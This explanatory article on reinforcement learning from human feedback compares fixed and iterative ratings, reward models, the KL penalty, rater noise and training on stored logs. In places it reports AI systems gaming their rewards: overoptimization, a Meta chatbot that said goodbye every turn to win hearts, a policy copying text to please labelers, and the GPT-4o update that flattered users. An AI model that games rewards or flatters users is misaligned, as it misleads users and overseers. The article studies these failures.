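# Fixed Human Ratings and Iterative Human Feedback in Reward-Based Training

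## The two settings and the terms needed to compare them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it does. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that is high when the system has done well, but for many tasks nobody can write a formula for it. Most readers can tell a good summary of an article from a bad one, for example, but few could state the rule they are using. RLHF bases the reward on such judgments instead. Companies have used it to train chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude.

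People can finish rating outputs before training starts, which gives developers a fixed dataset, or keep rating them as the system changes, which is iterative feedback. Developers can use the ratings to train a second model that imitates the raters, or to adjust the system directly. Researchers often conflate these two choices by using "offline" and "online" for both, and the meanings of these words vary between papers.

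### A model that writes summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. The post is the *prompt* and the summary is the *response*. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is a *policy* in the sense that it gives each possible summary of a post a probability, and training moves probability from some summaries to others. The *starting model* is the policy before training on human judgments. In this case it had already learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts.

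A *rating* is an absolute judgment of one response. OpenAI's labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A *comparison* is a judgment of which of two or more responses is better. OpenAI trained on comparisons, released 64,832 of them, and kept the ratings for assessing the finished policies.

That is a lot of human work, but far too little to score everything a policy writes during training. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used two million policy responses per training run but had at most about 60,000 human judgments. Both teams therefore trained a *reward model*, a separate model that learns from the human judgments and can then score any response.

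### From comparisons to rewards

Comparisons contain no scores, so something has to connect the two. The usual choice is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from a hidden positive strength $p$ for each item. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the total, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number, positive or negative, turns this into

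$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If summary A has a reward of 2 and summary B a reward of 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) = 7.39/10.11$, or 73%. Rewards of 9 and 8 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare this to the Elo system in chess in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In that system, the gap between two players' points is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

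Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether both summaries in a pair are good or both are bad. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that shifting rewards by any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy training should produce. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

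The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of reward. If half the labelers want short summaries and half want complete ones, the fitted difference is zero, the same as if they had all chosen at random. Most of the field makes this assumption. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call it unreasonable for data pooled across many raters, but they also adopt it for most of their analysis.

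To make a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took their summarizing model and added a final layer that outputs one number. The network reads the post $x$ and a complete summary $y$, and its output is the score $r(x,y)$. Training then adjusts the network to minimize the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the summary the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. Each comparison adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeler's actual choice. If the model puts A ahead of B by 1 and the labeler chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler chose B, it is 1.31. A model that scored the two equally would lose 0.69 either way.

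The loss also handles disagreement sensibly. If 100 labelers compare the same two summaries and 73 choose A, the average loss is lowest when A's reward is almost exactly 1 higher than B's. A bigger difference would reduce the total loss on the 73 choices by less than it would increase the total loss on the other 27. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four responses instead of two, which only requires putting all four terms in the formula's denominator.

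### The objective and its penalty

Once there is a reward model, training of the policy can begin. The policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. But the reward model is an estimate, and it is reliable only for summaries like those that people compared. The objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the starting model:

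$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The policy is $\pi$, the starting model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the strength of the *KL penalty*. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log\left(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right)$ over the responses that the policy currently produces. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favors responses that the starting model would rarely produce. In practice, the algorithm applies the penalty to each response separately. If training has made a summary ten times as probable, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the summary's reward.

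For the policy that maximizes this objective exactly, a reward difference of 1 between two summaries multiplies the starting odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by $e^{1/\beta}$. That factor is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1, so at 0.1 the policy almost never produces the lower-scoring summary.

The penalty mainly keeps the policy producing responses that the reward model can score reliably. *Coverage* is how well the judged responses represent those that the trained policy will produce. Where coverage is poor, the reward model's scores are unreliable, and training tends to favor responses whose scores are too high. This leads to *overoptimization*, in which the score keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, falls. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) includes the penalty in its training recipe for this reason. The penalty also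 keeps some variety in the output, since without it a policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In some of their tasks, Ziegler and colleagues had people judge only the style of a passage and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Policies can still drift a long way. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a training run at Anthropic in which the average ratio of new to old probability passed $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. Some methods measure the distance from a model other than the starting one. The method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the policy for moving away from a running average of its own recent parameters, so many small steps can add up to a large move from the starting model.

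### Two separate questions

Nothing so far requires people to give their judgments at a particular time or shows that a reward model is necessary. *Direct training* uses the judgments to adjust the policy without a reward model, as in the direct preference optimization (DPO) of Rafailov and colleagues. The choice of whether to fit a reward model is independent of whether the judgments stay fixed or people renew them as the policy changes.

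Methods exist for all four combinations. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm and colleagues learned a reward from a fixed set of people's ratings of about 2,500 news summaries, then used that reward to train a policy. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while their simulated robots and Atari players trained. In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (2023), Yang, Tao and colleagues trained a text-to-image generator. In one experiment, 16 people chose between two new images for each of 4,000 prompts. The team updated the generator directly from these choices and repeated the cycle ten times.

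| | Fixed judgments | Judgments renewed as the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model** | *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*: one set of ratings, then reinforcement learning on the learned reward | Christiano and colleagues: new comparisons arrive during training, and the reward model keeps learning from them |
| **Direct training** | Rafailov and colleagues: DPO on stored comparisons | Yang and colleagues: people judge new images in every round, and their choices update the generator |

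The bottom right cell covers quite different practices. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had a trainer watch a robot and send it positive or negative signals as it moved, each of which changed the policy immediately. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model from the software company Cursor that suggests edits to programmers. Here the judges are customers, who may not think of themselves as judging anything. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0, so a suggestion is worth showing only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. It takes one and a half to two hours to release a new version of the model to users and collect their responses for the next training step. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues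 report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor has since applied a similar approach to a second model, Composer.

Feedback can also be renewed more or less often, which a two-column table does not show. Asghari and colleagues compared three schedules, all with a reward model. The judgments came from a *simulated rater*, a larger model that Google had trained on real human feedback, rather than from people. On the first schedule, the rater judged only responses from the starting model. On the second, the team retrained after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, or 25,600 judgments, and sampled the next responses from the new policy. On the third, the team updated both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64.

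### Two meanings of "online"

A policy trained against a reward model generates new responses throughout training, even if the last human judgment is a year old. "Online" can therefore describe either the responses or the judgments, and researchers have used it for both.

Ziegler and colleagues used "online" and "offline" to describe how they collected human judgments. In their online runs, people kept labeling samples from the changing policy, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. In their offline runs, people labeled only samples from the starting model. Yet the policy in an offline run also generated two million fresh responses, and the reward model scored each one. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, would call that online. In their experiments at Google DeepMind, the online method samples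 responses from the current policy and ranks them with a preference model trained on the same stored comparisons that the offline method uses. Two years later Asghari and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, used "offline RLHF" for the same arrangement, in which the labels are fixed and a frozen reward model scores fresh responses.

Papers also differ in how they use "offline" and "iterative". Stiennon and colleagues called their setting offline, although they alternated between sending large batches to labelers and retraining on everything collected so far, which is iterative feedback with long rounds. Dong and colleagues define offline learning as training during which the rater can't be queried further, and online iterative training as querying people about the responses of intermediate models. In their own experiments, however, they replaced human raters with a preference model fitted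 to public datasets, because people were too expensive for an open-source project. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, use "iterative" for rounds of fresh responses labeled by a preference model that was fitted only once, to stored data.

The distinction matters because only new human ratings add information about people's judgments. Swamy and colleagues explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a dataset cannot increase the information it contains about its source. A frozen reward model is derived from the stored judgments. When it scores fresh responses from a policy trained on its scores, no new human judgment enters. Suppose the summarizing policy starts writing confident sentences that misstate the post, in a style no labeler ever saw. If the reward model scores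 such sentences highly, it will do the same for a million more samples, whereas one labeler could expose the mistake by reading a few.

Fresh responses scored by a frozen reward model may still produce a better policy than the stored comparisons alone, because the theorem limits the information available, not how well a given training method uses it. A practical exception to that limit occurs when the scorer has learned from a larger or more varied collection than the policy's own dataset, as in the work of Dong and colleagues. Its labels then carry information that is new to the policy, although they are still based on old judgments of other models' responses.

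Simulated raters make the two settings harder to tell apart in a paper, because a simulated rater is usually a frozen reward model too. The two roles differ in whether the learner already has the judgments used to train that model. In the experiments of Asghari and colleagues, the learner doesn't have them, so the policy's own reward model has to learn the simulated rater's preferences from its answers. Those answers are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so when two responses differ by 1 in reward, the simulated rater picks the worse one 27% of the time. Each new answer therefore adds information as a new human judgment would. But unlike the judgments of a pool of real labelers, all the answers come from one unchanging reward scale.

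## What human ratings and comparisons record, and how noisy they are

People use rating scales differently, even when they are experts with the same instructions. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to score works from 1 to 5. Every expert first studied reference paintings for each score and could go back to them at any time. Even so, the strictest expert's average score was 2.30 and the most generous expert's was 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. The experts worked in three panels that saw different paintings, which may explain some of the spread.

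Differences in how people use a rating scale matter when different people rate different responses. If a generous rater scores summary A and a strict one scores summary B, A looks better than it is. Developers can standardize the ratings by subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by that rater's standard deviation, a measure of how widely their scores spread. This works if every rater saw responses of about the same quality.

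A comparison avoids the problem, because a rater who thinks everything is mediocre can still pick the better of two summaries. But it does not record whether both summaries are good or both are bad, or how far apart they are in quality.

### What a comparison leaves out

People normally compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices do not show whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this caused a problem at Meta, where the team trained a model to play characters that users chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team looked for prompts that the policy handled badly by picking those with the lowest average reward. This selected four times too many role-playing and romantic conversations, because the reward model, which was trained on comparisons, gave systematically lower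 scores to longer conversations. The team switched to prompts on which the scores of different responses varied most.

Zhao and colleagues had a similar difficulty because their experts never compared a landscape with a flower painting. They used comparisons to rank the works within each category and ratings to place the rankings on the 1-to-5 scale. Their fixed points were a few works whose scores the experts closely agreed on. With these fixed points, two methods of turning comparisons into scores gave results that differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without them.

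The size of a difference matters when training has to trade one prompt against another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 to the developer. Model B has slightly better style on the other two, which is worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better by 100 to 0.4. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that sees only the winners of comparisons can always select the model the developer would prefer, however many comparisons it has. Such trade-offs do occur in training. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

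The Bradley-Terry formula infers the size of a difference between two responses from how often people choose each one. Whitfill and Slocum have two objections. First, nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with it, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. Because the frequencies are about the same, the formula gives both improvements about the same size. Second, most datasets contain only one comparison of any two responses, so there is no frequency to observe. A reward model can pool similar pairs, which helps with the second problem but not the first.

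Inconsistent choices create another ambiguity. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the amount of noise vary from prompt to prompt:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{q(x)}\right)$$

Here $q(x)$ is larger for prompts where people choose less consistently, for example because the request is vague. Multiplying the reward difference and $q$ by the same number leaves the probability unchanged. If 73% of raters prefer A, the difference could be 1 on a prompt where $q$ is 1, or 3 on a prompt where $q$ is 3. More comparisons of the same two responses would not show which is correct.

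One remedy is to ask raters how strong their preference is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset of 40,476 comparisons, each scored from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). But strength is itself a kind of rating, so raters differ on it too. In the parts of the dataset that Scale AI's labelers judged, most scores were close to −2 or 2. In the multilingual part, which another contractor's labelers judged, they clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suspect that the contractors trained their labelers differently, although easier prompts could also explain the difference.

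Khorasani and colleagues used these strengths in a modified form of DPO that also estimates $q$ for each prompt and corrects for response length. It beat standard DPO in 65% to 68% of comparisons, judged by a reward model instead of people. Because the method changes three things at once, the result does not show how much the strengths contributed.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labelers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with the other, and divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. Money has the advantage that $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a response rated 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgments, which the labelers said took roughly 6% to 10% longer each than a plain comparison. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error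 than one trained only on the choices, but the test favored the first model because the second had never been trained on amounts.

Comparisons can also be easier for a reward model to learn from. Christiano and colleagues fitted reward models either to comparisons of short clips or to the clips' total scores. A program generated both kinds of label from the task's true reward, so they contained no human error. Comparisons worked much better for simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied widely in size and were hard to predict. For Atari games, where the team had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. The team asked people for comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to be consistent that way, and Ziegler and colleagues had the same experience in early tests.

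### How often people agree

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) measured how well raters agreed about translations from German into English. Sixteen students rated 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 students compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance, was 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the comparisons. Standardizing each student's ratings raised alpha for the ratings to 0.28.

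The students also judged some items twice. They were more consistent with themselves when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. After Kreutzer and colleagues removed the least consistent students, agreement rose to 0.51 among the eight remaining raters and to 0.39 among the five remaining in the comparison group. The comparisons should have had an advantage, since the researchers had chosen pairs that differed widely in quality by an automatic measure.

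Zhao and colleagues got a result more favorable to comparisons in a study where the same experts both scored and compared paintings. To compare the two methods directly, they converted each expert's scores into implied comparisons, so that a 4 and a 3 became a win for the painting scored 4. Agreement on a scale like alpha's was 0.37 for real comparisons and 0.31 for implied ones. All five experts on a panel agreed on 42% of the real comparisons and 29% of the implied ones.

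Differences in how generously the experts score cannot explain this gap, because each implied comparison uses only one expert's scores. The coarse scale might explain part of it, since any two paintings with the same score become a tie. The experts also made the comparisons two days after the ratings, when they already knew the paintings. Comparing took about 108 hours of expert time and rating took about 7, partly because there were far more pairs than paintings.

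The two studies suggest that comparisons have a modest advantage over ratings when nobody cleans the data. Developers can close much of that gap by standardizing the ratings, and there is no equivalent correction for comparisons. People also differ in how readily they declare ties when comparing. Among the painting experts, one never declared a tie and another did so for about a quarter of the pairs.

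Agreement on ordinary language tasks is often low. On four-way choices, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labelers 38% of the time on the sentiment of a text and 46% of the time on summaries. A common correction for chance is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

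which gives 0.47 for the researchers among themselves, and 0.17 and 0.28 for the researchers with the labelers. The labelers' choices were the ones that trained the policy. Many of the responses were similar, however, because they came from the same policy, and near-ties produce disagreement even among careful people.

More recent figures vary widely. For *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, three people made pairwise choices about the same conversations. Any two of them agreed between 49% and 63% of the time, with $\kappa$ from −0.02 to 0.23, but three people are too few to generalize much about raters. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for HelpSteer3, using a version of $\kappa$ that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, but they calculated it after cleaning the data. Three to five labelers judged each pair, and the team kept the three judgments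 that were closest together. It then discarded any pair on which those three differed by more than 2 points. The 0.89 is therefore weak evidence of how often two labelers would agree on unfiltered pairs.

### Random error and shared bias

Some disagreement comes from slips and passing moods, and collecting more judgments can cancel it out. Suppose three raters judge a pair independently and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time ($0.7^3$) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time ($3\times0.7^2\times0.3$), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five raters, this rises to 84%.

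Training can average out labeling errors without a vote. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair. They trained one reward model only on the pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair with one of its three labels picked at random. On pairs with unanimous labels, both models were right about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a baseline without this training. The noisier labels did no harm, probably because there were more of them and their errors were not all in the same direction. Nie and colleagues caution that their task was judging how engaging a reply was, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

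Noisy test labels can hide a model's improvement. When the team scored the same models against single random labels, the baseline got 59.0% and the trained models got 59.0% and 60.2%, so the improvement almost vanished. If 30% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores only 70%, and one that improves from 80% to 90% correct appears to go from 62% to 66%. Noise at that level shrinks any measured gain by 60%.

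The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for mistakes, but it makes them very rare when one response is much better. People also press the wrong button on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, and half of those answers will be right by luck. The predicted chance that the rater prefers A becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(r_A-r_B)+0.05$$

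which always lies between 5% and 95%. The effect is to limit the damage from a single wrong answer. If A's reward is 5 higher than B's and the rater picks B, the loss is 5.0 under the original formula and 2.9 under this one, and it can never exceed 3.0. One careless click then has less power to shrink a difference that many other comparisons support. The 10% was an assumption, not a measurement.

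The same experiments give an idea of how much human noise hurts training, because Christiano and colleagues compared their contractors with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On simulated robot tasks, a human answer was between half as useful and just as useful as one of the program's answers. On Atari games, training with human labels often worked about as well as training with 40% fewer labels from the program. On one robot task, human answers worked better than the program's, apparently because the contractors were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which helped it learn.

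Majority voting does not remove a bias that raters share. Suppose that on some pairs the worse summary sounds more confident, and each rater is right only 30% of the time. The majority of three independent raters is then right 22% of the time, and adding more raters with the same bias lowers that further. The agreement rate does not reveal the problem, because two independent raters agree on 58% of pairs whether each is right 70% or 30% of the time. A reward model fitted to the biased choices learns to score confident-sounding summaries higher, and more labels with the same bias reinforce that pattern.

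The labelers in Ziegler and colleagues' study may have rewarded something other than what the developers wanted. Some took copied sentences as a quick sign that a summary was accurate, and the policy learned mostly to copy. Ziegler and colleagues warn against relying on the people who trained a policy to evaluate it. Good ratings from those people show that the policy fits their judgments, but not that their judgments capture what the developers want.

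Careful instructions may help labelers focus on substance. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which added comparisons to an existing set of ratings, told labelers to do this and had them justify their choices. A language model then sorted the justifications. About 90% mentioned qualities close to those the dataset was meant to measure, such as helpfulness and correctness. Only 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user's views. The paper takes this as a sign that the instructions worked, which is plausible, but people do not always notice, or admit, that a confident tone has swayed them.

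### Ratings left by the people who use a product

Companies can also learn from users' reactions, which come from the people the product is for, whereas hired labelers apply the company's guidelines. But users choose when to react, and usually they don't. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from the Meta AI chatbot received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply. The hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. In the training data, every message without a heart counted as a negative example, although a user who doesn't react may be satisfied.

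Han and colleagues fitted a reward model to a fixed set of a million past messages to predict the chance that a user would react with a heart. They then trained policies using this prediction and rewards for helpfulness and safety. The reward models scored new responses, but the user reactions they had learned from stayed the same. In a live test, the policy with the most weight on hearts received them on about 0.13% of messages, compared with about 0.10% for the baseline, an increase of 28%.

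The share of the chatbot's replies containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye in every turn. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal. Filtering the data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

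The main problem here was that a heart often marks a pleasant ending, which is a poor guide to whether the reply was useful. Noise was a smaller problem. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly on hearts, the average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts, and users did give more hearts to the new policy.

Nie and colleagues found related biases in thumbs-up reactions. Users tended to leave clarifying questions unrated and reward the final answer, so a model of their reactions scored long answers above clarifying questions. Users also reacted at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The share of positive reactions differed so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, that a reward model could predict reactions well by recognizing the use without judging the reply. The team kept predicted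 reactions as one of the scores for selecting training examples, but decided not to use them directly as a reward in reinforcement learning.

User ratings can also be too noisy to train on. Kreutzer and colleagues describe an earlier online shopping project that collected 148,000 star ratings of about 70,000 translated product titles. Training on these ratings failed, although training on simulated ratings in the same domain had worked, so Kreutzer and colleagues attributed the failure to unreliable user ratings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites the same project as an example of noise that prevents learning completely. By contrast, Kreutzer and colleagues used the students' ratings of 800 translations to improve a translation system by more than one point on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.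 The tasks differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that careful ratings can be far more useful than a large number of careless ones.

The best-known case of biased user feedback is an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted a few days earlier, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much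 focus on short-term feedback. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data, so how much of the flattery it caused is unknown.

Tests before the release had looked good. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and use of the product. If users like to hear that they are right, a flattering model will score well on all of these measures, just as it did on the training signal. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the trial users seemed to like the model.

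### Standards that change as the policy improves

Pooling judgments from different rounds assumes that a response would get the same judgment in any of them. An experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues suggests that this is not always so. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route without crossing certain squares. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50, for punishment, and 50, for reward. In the third and last round, every trainer saw the dog take the same route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. The dog's behavior in earlier rounds had differed between trainers.

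| What the dog did in the first two rounds | Average feedback on the first step of the last round |
|---|---|
| Walked through the forbidden squares | +9.8 |
| Took the same long route | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

The first group rewarded a step that the other two punished. The trainers seem to have judged the step against what they had come to expect. MacGlashan and colleagues model this with the *advantage*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

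$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total reward when the policy chooses that first action too. The action's advantage is $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, which is positive if the action is better than what the policy usually does and shrinks as the policy improves.

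Suppose raters report the quality of a summary minus the average quality they are used to. A summary of quality 5 gets +2 when the policy's average is 3, and −1 once the average has risen to 6. These ratings work for direct training that uses each one as it arrives, because they indicate whether the current policy should produce similar summaries more or less often. MacGlashan and colleagues built their robot-training method on this idea of feedback relative to the current policy. But a reward model fitted to ratings from both rounds would have two different scores for the same summary and would predict something like 0.5.

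This kind of drift affects comparisons less. If the other summary has a quality of 3, the two summaries are rated +2 and 0 in the early round, and −1 and −3 in the later one. The difference is 2 both times because the raters' expectations cancel out. The drift may also be weaker for people who label text, since the dog's trainers knew how it had behaved before, but anyone who reads hundreds of responses will form some idea of what is normal.

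Standards for comparisons can also change when a company revises its guidelines, as Nie and colleagues did after one version of their model used too many emojis. They collected new comparisons as the model changed, and a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 matched 72.5% of the labelers' choices in that month's batch of stored conversations. In the next three batches it matched only 56% to 58%. A later reward model, trained on all four batches, matched about 74% of the choices in both the first batch and the last. That would have been difficult if labelers had started to contradict their earlier judgments, so most of the drop probably came from changes in the conversations rather than in the labelers' standards. Nie and colleagues attribute the labelers' consistency to guidelines that they otherwise kept almost unchanged.

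## Training a model directly on stored ratings

A company that has logged its chatbot's responses and people's ratings of them can train a new policy on that log alone. People finish rating the responses before training starts, and most of the methods don't sample new responses during training. These methods differ in how they use each stored rating.

Suppose a chatbot answers a common question with response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time. Users approve of A in 50% of cases and of B in 80%. If the counts match these rates, a log of 100 answers contains 90 As, 45 of them approved, and 10 Bs, 8 of them approved. The overall approval rate is 53%, and always giving B would raise it to 80%.

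### Imitating well-rated responses

The simplest method is to discard the poorly rated responses and train the policy to imitate the rest. In the example, 53 approved responses remain, of which 8 are B. A policy that imitates them gives B 15% of the time instead of 10%, and its approval rate rises only from 53% to 54.5%. Filtering keeps many As because the old policy produced so many of them.

A second method weights each response by its rating. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scored as 1 and 0, this is the same as filtering. On a five-star scale, three-star responses also get some weight, so training uses more of the data but also teaches the policy to imitate mediocre responses. Subtracting the average rating from each rating first partly fixes this. In the example, an approval then counts as 0.47 and a disapproval as −0.53. The weights add up to −2.7 for the 90 As and +2.7 for the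 10 Bs, so training makes A less likely and B more likely.

Comparing each rating with the average works less well when the log has only one rated response per prompt, because the average then comes from other prompts. Two stars may be the highest rating any response to a hard prompt could get, but training would still push the policy away from a two-star response if the average were higher.

Conditioning keeps the bad responses and labels them. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a special token marks each training response as good or bad. Once the model is in use, developers supply the "good" token to request a good response. With a rating scale, they could request five stars instead. This lets the policy learn from every response, but if it learns the log perfectly, requesting a good response gives the same mix as filtering, with B 15% of the time.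 Ethayarajh and colleagues compared conditioning with DPO on seven models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4, rather than people, judged the responses. DPO did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up.

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried both filtering and weighting on real ratings, the noisy ones from the online shopping project. eBay users had scored product titles that eBay's system translated from English into Spanish. The starting model had learned from 2.7 million sentence pairs, none of them product titles.

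| Training on the log | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.4 |
| Weighting by rating | 28.2 |
| Weighting by random ratings | 28.2 |
| Imitating the five-star titles | 34.4 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.2 |
| Imitating all the titles | 34.5 |

Filtering looks like a success until one reads the next row. Only 55% of the random selection had five stars, yet it worked about as well, and the differences between the three imitation runs were not statistically significant. The policy improved because it saw translated product titles at all, and the stars added nothing measurable. Any claim that filtering by ratings works needs a control like this one. (In the imitation runs, the team also sampled five fresh translations of each title and rewarded their overlap with the stored one, but this involved no new human judgments.)

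The weighting runs used the same titles but showed no such gain, presumably because weighting pushes the policy away from titles with below-average ratings. A variant that also fitted a reward model to the star ratings raised the predicted rating by 1.5 points but left BLEU unchanged, because the reward model gave overly high ratings to translations with serious errors.

Kreutzer and colleagues had more success with users' searches and clicks than with star ratings. They collected about 164,000 cases in which a user searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, then rewarded the policy for using the words in the search. Compared with simply imitating the same titles, this barely changed BLEU, but it raised a measure of how well the translations matched users' searches from 63% to 68%. Some improvement was to be expected, because the team trained on nearly the same measure. Still,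 unlike star ratings, searches show which words users wanted.

### Correcting for what the old policy produced

Imitation stays close to the old policy because frequent responses dominate the log. *Importance weighting*, also called inverse propensity scoring, corrects for this by dividing by how likely each response was when the old policy produced it. The estimated average rating of a new policy $\pi$ is

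$$\hat{V}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i|x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{log}}(y_i|x_i)}\,R_i$$

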